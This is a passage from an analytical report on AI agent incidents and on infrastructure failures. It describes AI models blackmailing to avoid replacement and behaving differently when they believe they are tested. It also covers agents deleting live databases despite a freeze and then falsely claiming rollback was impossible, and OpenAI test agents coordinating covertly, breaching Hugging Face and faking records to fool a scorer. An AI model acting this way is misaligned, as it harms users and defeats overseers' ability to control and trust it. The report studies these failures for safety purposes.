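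A model can behave very differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. Runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a tester who saw mainly the second group would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the first by a factor of about eight.

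OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its alignment results for Astra can establish. It also reports that the model sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and in some cases acts on this reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that a better score can't justify much confidence in a model this aware of tests and this good at evading monitors. The commentary also accepts that Astra is much better behaved than Sol in everyday use. For a utility, good everyday conduct lowers the number of ordinary accidents, but does little to rule out that a model is waiting for a chance to commit sabotage.

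According to Nexairi Mentis, the models in the April 2026 study by Souly and colleagues did not reliably distinguish the test from real use. This makes the absence of sabotage in that study more informative. Realistic tests are probably easier to build for office work and coding than for a regional power grid, where a convincing simulation needs years of plausible weather, faults and messages from staff.

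It is also dangerous for a model to mistake real equipment for a simulation. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. AISI is unsure when, or to what extent, its agents in July understood that their targets were real. An agent trained in a grid simulator and then deployed in a control room could cut power to a real town by opening a breaker that it believed was simulated.

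## Incident reports from deployed and tested AI agents

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and run programs from requests in plain English. He had declared a freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his approval. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reconstructed the incident from Lemkin's posts. Apollo cited it as an example of deviation, the mildest of its three degrees of loss of control.

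The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and got the data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including its coverage of database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, its false report could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If an agent at a waterworks burned out a pump and then wrongly reported that the standby wouldn't start, the duty engineer might waste an hour before checking.

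When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation even if it has no access to the real one. The deletion seems best described as a malfunction, since nobody has identified a goal it served. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a planning-only mode, better rollback, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. The separation matters most because it works even when the agent ignores its instructions.

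In 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and the backups stored with it. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting company Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

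Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, thinks it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its programming interface, which agents use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the interface. PocketOS's backups were also less independent than they looked, because one command could destroy them along with the original database.

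### The agent or its permissions?

Replit and Railway both accepted that their products had let an agent do too much, but Amazon has been much less willing to accept that its AI tools were partly at fault.

An interruption in December 2025 affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

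Amazon employees gave the newspaper a different account, which The Decoder summarised. One senior employee counted at least two outages in which engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

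The two accounts of the December outage can both be true, because an agent causes this kind of outage only when it has been given excessive permissions and uses them badly. A person could have made the same mistake, as Amazon says, but an agent that takes more actions will make it more often at the same error rate. If an engineer and an agent with the same permissions each make one destructive slip in 10,000 actions, an engineer who takes 50 actions a day will slip about once in 200 working days, while an agent that takes 2,000 will slip about every five days. Access rules that were tolerable for human staff can therefore become dangerous when agents work under them.

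Amazon also has an interest in defending Kiro because it sells the product, and outsiders can't check how much the employees saw because they spoke anonymously. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible whichever account is right.

The dispute resumed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. During one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or access their accounts for six hours. Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that an internal document at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss the document, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions. CNBC reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell,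 had written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established.

Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI, because its systems should have stopped one team's error from spreading so far.

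Even if all of this is true, the accident closely resembles the earlier example of a grid assistant that relies on an old manual. An investigator using STPA would list both the bad advice and the lack of a limit on its effects, and would want to fix both.

### Robotaxis that stop together

Databases and websites are easier to restore than physical equipment. The clearest physical failures of AI fleets so far have come from self-driving taxis, which usually stop when they encounter a situation they can't handle. Stopping is a good rule for a single car, but it works less well when hundreds of cars encounter the same problem at once.

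On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at or near the dark intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and human drivers had to drive around them. Waymo suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote employee to confirm that its software has interpreted the situation correctly. The blackout produced so many requests at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

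Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet normally sends 100 requests an hour and the staff can answer 200. If a blackout raises the number to 500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After thirty minutes, about 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 45 minutes. This happens even though the staff are working at their usual speed and the software is following its rules. It is close to Perrow's normal accident, and it is also a common-mode failure, because the cars share both their software and the people who answer their requests.

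A communications fault can also stop self-driving cars. In August 2023 about ten cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said a music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network that linked the cars to its staff. These stoppages were minor compared with a serious crash, but a stopped car can hold up an ambulance, and power cuts and overloaded networks are most likely when ambulances are busiest.

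### The Hugging Face breach

The largest known incident involving AI agents began as a test. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI resumed trials with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal server, and roughly 700 of these later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

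Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control misaligned AI. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

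The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

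In effect, the agents broke into another company to pass a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run. Most of them already had the right code and could have gained nothing from the attack.

This is an unusual example of a proxy objective because these agents acted on a mistaken guess about the reward, whereas the agents in the traffic studies exploited the reward their designers had written. A designer could have searched the real scoring code thoroughly for loopholes without predicting the behaviour. Similarly, a maintenance agent might falsify records to pass an audit that nobody had planned.

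The agents also did things together that one agent probably couldn't have done alone. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to run risky experiments for the group. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of scope. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because it thought it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

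The copies of a model in the ten waterworks example failed together because they shared a flaw, but here the copies also recruited one another.

OpenAI's timeline shows how long the activity continued before the company understood it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
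| 4 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the shared server |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident; its later rebuild of the server also wipes the message board |
| 8 July | Tests resume, and agents create a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
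| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI sets off an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |

The alert came eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The most instructive was an outage on 4 July that looked like an overloaded server, so the staff repaired the server, closed some security holes and restarted the tests. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know the significance of what another team had seen in May. They mistook the result of misaligned behaviour for something close to an ordinary fault, as the imagined city might if its repair agent caused a blackout.

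Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack at its height. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster on 19 July. With longer runs or a more useful target, the first attack might have lasted until then.

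The agents did limited harm. They obtained some private data and many credentials. OpenAI says the attack on its own systems didn't affect customer data or its products. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which makes the breach an accident in the sense used here. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

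The record of the breach is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to focus on 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the public depends on the company's account of the missed signs in May and of the final week. The investigators did not examine the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, though the investigators say the report notes any important removals.

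Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long. This was far too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked. Agents had developed this technique to fool the scorer, and all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of it.

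Anthropic's four cases and the UK AI Security Institute's July runs also began as hacking tests. All of these agents were instructed to break into something, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent that schedules pump repairs would go beyond its task.

### How close any case came to catastrophe

None of these incidents meets the legal thresholds in California or New York, and none has a verified cost near Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold. The table sorts them by route and by Apollo's severity levels.

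| Incident | Route | Severity | Why the harm stayed limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, 2025 | Malfunction | Deviation | The rollback feature worked |
| PocketOS database, 2026 | Malfunction | Deviation | Railway recovered the data |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | Disputed; malfunction if Kiro contributed | Deviation | One service failed in one region |
| Amazon retail site, 2026 | Malfunction in the one incident that Amazon links to an AI tool | Deviation | The outages lasted hours |
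| Robotaxi stalls, 2023 and 2025 | Malfunction, with a common-mode cause | Deviation | The cars stopped instead of driving on |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Proxy objective | Deviation by known cost, but hard to contain | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion |

The Amazon outages probably come closest to Apollo's threshold in financial losses. Amazon's total revenue is roughly $700 billion a year, or about $480 million every six hours. That is a generous upper limit for the revenue lost in the six-hour outage, because Amazon's cloud business kept running and many shoppers presumably came back later, and it is still only about a third of the threshold. Amazon didn't identify in its statement which of the four incidents involved the AI tool, so AI may have caused none of the loss.

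The Hugging Face breach is the hardest incident to rank by severity. It cost little, but it crossed into a second company, lasted for days and involved hundreds of agents that passed on one another's work. An equally persistent incident inside a power company would be much more alarming, even if the first week's losses were just as low.

No case here involved an AI system deliberately damaging physical equipment, and there is no confirmed case of any other kind of sabotage by a system in ordinary use. The agents at OpenAI knocked out a server, but they did so by overusing it, and they needed it to keep working.

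### What the collections of incidents can show

A clean record means little if serious incidents would have gone unnoticed, so the method of finding them matters. The most ambitious search is by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for reports of AI misbehaviour on the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

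A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, then removed clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each of these out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary mistakes. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

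| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents received the minimum qualifying score of 5. This score means that scheming, or something related to it, is a better explanation than a mundane one, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source a little doubtful. A minimum of 6 would have left 182 incidents, and a minimum of 7 would have left 30. The count also includes behaviour that the researchers call "scheming-related", such as openly ignoring an instruction, so the incidents are not all cases of AI scheming. Many of them did real damage, however, such as the loss of important files.

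In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released the agent's instructions, which included nothing like this. The agent again seems to have pursued a proxy objective, in this case getting its code accepted.

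To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than a person, because a joint verdict reduces the effect of each expert's quirks and so is easier to agree with. The researchers also chose Claude because it did best of nine models on these same 52 posts, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Some of the screenshots could also have been fake.

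Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7, so more talk about scheming doesn't fully explain the rise. But the study has no figure for how much people used AI agents. The rate of incidents per session would have stayed about the same if use grew fivefold over those months, and more than doubled if use only doubled. Without usage data, no one can turn the 698 incidents into a probability that a given agent will misbehave.

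Collections based on news reports have different weaknesses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's whole study, so hundreds of incidents appear as one. Another, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes outages in both the retail store and the cloud business to AI, which Amazon denies. A count of the entries would therefore combine disputed events, single events and summaries of many events.

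Incident databases also depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported catalogue, documents the Replit deletion with articles such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The deletion was easy to report because Lemkin described his experience on X in real time and quoted the chatbot's apologies. If an agent had deleted a small water company's maintenance records, the company would have had good reason to restore them without publicizing the incident.

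Companies' own disclosures fill some of this gap, but they introduce a new bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference could just as easily come from how much each company publishes as from how often its models misbehave, since a company that looks hard for misconduct and reports it will seem worse than one that doesn't look.

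Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR picked the 18 as the most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating, so they aren't a representative sample either. In 25 of the 44 cases the agent exceeded its instructions and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, though the faked records in the Hugging Face transcripts make that less reassuring. METR says it can't rule out much more serious incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

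All these collections are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One documented deletion proves that an agent can ignore a freeze. The absence of a documented catastrophe is good evidence that no AI agent has caused a disaster too large to hide, but much weaker evidence against faults that haven't yet done any harm, such as a wrongly set relay that hasn't been through a storm.

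After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on AI companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder. The breach is one of the few incidents where the share of agents involved can be estimated even roughly. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined the attack were at most about 3.5% of them. But most of the 700 joined after finding the message board, so this figure can't be used to predict how many agents would misbehave without it.

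## Large infrastructure failures and the part AI played in them

None of the reported incidents involves an AI agent disabling a power grid or an air traffic network, so the best evidence of how much damage one bad repair can do comes from repairs by people. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped nearly all departures in the country for more than four hours. The problem began when a technician installed one device at a remote site in Arkansas. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

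### How one device stopped American air traffic

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar and radio signals to the centres where air traffic controllers work. L3Harris, a defence and technology company, has run the network since 2002 and is replacing its copper wires with optical fibre. A new device from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), translates between the old equipment and newer digital equipment.

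The television station WSVN described the failure in detail, based on testimony to Congress by the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford. L3Harris first tried to install the device at El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, but failed and stopped work. On 13 November a technician tried again, and the device still didn't configure properly. The technician didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault, and eventually "forced it through", as Bedford put it.

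The device then flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line, at a rate of about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described a loop in which the same data kept circulating. Messages caught in a loop never reach a destination, so they pile up on top of new ones. The older routers couldn't handle the load, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Some of these centres had trouble with both their main and backup lines. According to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*, a controller in Chicago reported losing all radio frequencies and the automatic system for handing aircraft over to colleagues.

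IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* reports that the instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern Time and that the FAA stopped departures 18 minutes later. Investigators traced the flood to El Dorado and to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, and the FAA reopened the airspace at 8:15 p.m. It later switched off the suspect function on more than 60 other Juniper devices.

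El Dorado counted as a noncritical site, and the technician worked there unsupervised on a Friday afternoon, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. The rating is a poor guide to how much trouble the site could cause elsewhere, though it makes sense if it measures how much the FAA depends on the site. A utility that let an AI agent work alone only on its least important substations could make the same mistake if all its substations shared a network.

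Past experience also gave little warning of the failure. Officials said that L3Harris's technician was an Air Force veteran who had done this kind of work many times, and that the same devices had been installed on the FAA network at least 68 times without trouble. But 68 successful installations rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 4%. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers. If one installation in 1,000 went this badly, the programme would produce three or four such failures.

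### What the ground stop cost

The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop didn't directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Cirium, an aviation data company, counted nearly 19,400 flights that were cancelled or never left by Monday morning, about 18% of the schedule. The FAA's figure is safer to quote for cancellations because Cirium's isn't limited to them.

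The most useful cost estimate comes from Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, which put the loss to travellers at more than $1.9 billion, according to WHMI's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*. The estimate covers only delays and cancellations beyond the normal number from Friday to Monday.

Estimates of the airlines' own losses vary more. Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding* reports that the investment firm Raymond James expected nine American and Canadian airlines to lose more than $1 billion. Bernstein, another investment firm, put the cost to the four largest US airlines at $345 million or more (Vasile, 2026, *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars*). The two estimates are closer than these totals suggest, since Raymond James's lowest figures for American, Delta and United add up to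 $318 million. Adding the airlines' losses to the travellers' would count some money twice, because a refund costs the airline the same amount it saves the passenger.

The ground stop's $1.9 billion cost scores 63 on Apollo's scale, just high enough to count as bounded loss of control. The ground stop wasn't a loss of control over an AI system, but it shows that a single maintenance error can cost that much. Apollo's review found no concrete scenario in that cost range.

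Nearly all of this loss was time and money, because air traffic has a fairly safe state to fall back on. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, though 827 had diverted by early evening, most of them back to where they took off. Stopping departures, like switching a traffic signal to flashing red, causes long queues but prevents crashes. An electricity grid has no equivalent, because switching it off causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent.

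### Four explanations of the same failure

Three weeks after the ground stop, the organisations involved still disagreed about its cause.

| Who | Explanation | What they had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford, for the FAA | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line exposed a weakness in the network's design | The FAA is responsible for the network |
| Duffy, for the Transportation Department | L3Harris set up a sound device wrongly and monitored the network poorly | He wanted $50 billion from Congress for upgrades |
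| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made this worse | The FAA pays it about $1 billion a year |
| HPE | The device worked as L3Harris had configured it | HPE's subsidiary made the device |

These explanations overlap a good deal. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said L3Harris had left on a multicasting feature, which sends one message to many receivers, although the device didn't need it. The unnecessary feature, an old router that handled its messages badly and a broken fibre line may all have been needed to produce the flood. That would make the outage close to one of Perrow's normal accidents.

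The remaining dispute affects the repair. L3Harris (2026) said it had worked with its suppliers and the FAA to identify the cause and limit the danger, and it has asked a router manufacturer to change its software. According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, HPE replied that it doesn't make the router in question. Cisco, which made the older routers, has not commented. If the settings were the whole problem, the FAA can correct them on each device. If the two types of equipment interact badly even with sensible settings, it may need new software before the other conversions can go ahead.

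The parties also disagree about access to the evidence. Duffy told senators that L3Harris hadn't handed over its network logs from that day. The company replied that it had given the FAA full access and officials had begun reading the logs on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to examine the testing, installation and monitoring, along with possible misrepresentations by L3Harris. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he also admitted the FAA's oversight of the company had fallen short.

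None of these explanations involves AI. On the first day, though, people had an obvious reason to suspect it, because three days earlier the FAA had extended an $875 million AI system called SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that officials were looking for a link, but he and other officials soon said there was no sign of one. The system's maker denied any connection, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. SMART predicts congestion and recommends routes for human staff to consider, so it is unlikely to have caused a flood of messages from a radio site.

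The investigators knew which device was involved and when it happened, and they could question the technician, but after three weeks they still had four possible explanations. If an AI agent had forced the installation through, they would also have had to ask whether it had malfunctioned, was trying to meet a target for completed jobs, or meant to cause the flood.

People have caused similar failures before. A shorter nationwide ground stop in January 2023 began when contract workers deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*. In 2009 a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. These cases suggest that a strange new failure need not have a new kind of cause.

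### Repairs prompted by AI

AI probably did contribute indirectly to some of the other outages that month. Microsoft's Outlook email service failed on 12 November, the day before the ground stop. In the following week Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and so did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service.

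*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) contains the main public evidence on the cause. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed software patches meant to close security flaws that AI had found. The Washington Sun likewise reported that the banks' chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches caused the disruptions. The businesses gave no clear public explanation.

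Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, which left accidents and unrelated small attacks as possible causes. That did not mean they endorsed the patch theory. A Fortune headline from 17 November nevertheless described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI".

The evidence that patches were a cause is therefore fairly good for the banks and the NSA, although it comes only from a spokesperson and a Washington Sun report of what people told Congress. It is much weaker for Microsoft, because neither source, as Forlini describes them, connected Microsoft to the patches. Mullin doubted that the Outlook failure was related to the ground stop.

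Advanced AI models find software flaws much faster than people used to, and attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws, so companies want to fix them quickly. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work with 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. But every patch changes a working system, and staff may need days to find out whether it breaks something else.

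Suppose a bank can fully test 100 patches a week, and one such patch in 1,000 causes an outage. The bank then has an outage about every ten weeks. If AI raises the number of patches to 400 a week and the staff test each one only briefly, perhaps one in 100 will cause an outage. The bank then has four outages a week, forty times as many as before. The extra patches account for a factor of four and the weaker testing for a factor of ten.

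Rushing can still be the right decision for each patch. Suppose an outage costs the bank $10 million and a successful attack costs $200 million. Installing the patch at once has an expected outage cost of $100,000. Full testing lowers that to $10,000 but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. Rushing is better for the bank if the chance of a successful attack during the delay is more than about one in 2,200. This calculation leaves out the customers who can't pay for food during the outage, and the other banks, which may install the same faulty patch in the same week and fail together.

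Cliff Steinhauer, of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, told Forlini that the disruption is a phase companies have to go through, and compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs. He hopes the number of new flaws will peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Such a decline is plausible for old software that rarely changes, but less likely if AI also helps people write new software faster than they can check it, or if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

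Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, thinks the weak point is the approval step. The person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not all the systems the patch will affect. The tired grid operator who accepted bad advice was in a similar position. Here, though, the AI may have been right about the flaw without having any information about what else the patch would break.

This makes the outages hard to classify. If the AI only found a real flaw, and people broke the system while fixing it, the AI worked as intended but put people under more pressure than they could handle. That isn't a malfunction, pursuit of a bad proxy or sabotage. If the AI also wrote the patch, or wrongly assured the staff that the patch was safe, the outage was partly an AI malfunction. "AI-driven patches" could describe either case, and Forlini notes that nobody has established what the AI told the people who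 approved them.

November may not have been unusual at all. Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared the recent outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit" but not significantly (MeriTalk, 2026). The comparison is useful because a famous failure makes people notice smaller ones they would otherwise have ignored.

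But a count of outages doesn't measure harm, since a nationwide ground stop adds no more to it than the failure of a small internet provider. Karas described the ground stop and the Microsoft failure as big events. If his week ended on Sunday 15 November, it also came too early to include the NSA and bank outages. And companies had been patching flaws found by AI for at least several weeks by then, so the year he used for comparison may already include some of the effect. His figures are good evidence against a sudden wave of outages across the internet, but they can't show what caused the few large ones.

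### Three earlier failures of automation

Older disasters are easier to assess because investigators have had time to finish their work. Three of them involved automation or software that failed in a way people couldn't see or correct in time.

The first is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which began in Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company, stopped working, and the operators got no warning. The backup server took over the stalled software and soon failed too. Technical staff restarted the main server, but this didn't restore the alarms, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. Over the next hour, power lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, which pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The operators dismissed phone calls about the trouble because their screens looked normal. Shortly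 after 4 p.m. the overload spread, and most of the affected region lost power within minutes.

The bug was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes use the same data with particular timing. A manager at General Electric, which had supplied the software, said customers had run it for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air plane with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the crew cut power to the motor it used and landed safely. Engineers worked on the plane overnight but missed the faulty sensor. The crew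 of the following flight didn't cut the power, and the plane crashed into the sea after they had countered MCAS more than twenty times. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after one of its sensors also gave false readings.

The third failure began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a small configuration file to computers that ran its protective software. The software was designed for 20 pieces of information, but the file made it look for a 21st. It then tried to read memory it wasn't supposed to access, and Windows immediately crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because of a separate bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them one by one.

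| Failure | Toll | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | About 50 million people lost power; estimated US cost of $4–10 billion; about 90 extra deaths in New York City by one estimate | A separate warning that the alarms had stopped |
| 737 MAX crashes | 346 deaths; about 20 months before US airlines could fly the plane again | A comparison of the two sensors, and a limit on repeated commands |
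| CrowdStrike update | About 8.5 million computers crashed; estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft | A trial on a small share of computers first |

These safeguards don't require anyone to predict the exact fault. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, so it would ignore a bad reading whether a mechanic, a bird or a manufacturing defect caused it. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

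### How far these cases apply to AI agents

The comparison works best for malfunctions. An AI agent that maintains alarm software could restart a server and close the job without checking the alarms, as FirstEnergy's staff did. A separate warning would catch this mistake equally well whether a person or an AI made it. The Ohio software had run for three million hours without meeting the conditions that triggered its hidden bug, which is also a reason to be careful about relying on an agent's clean record.

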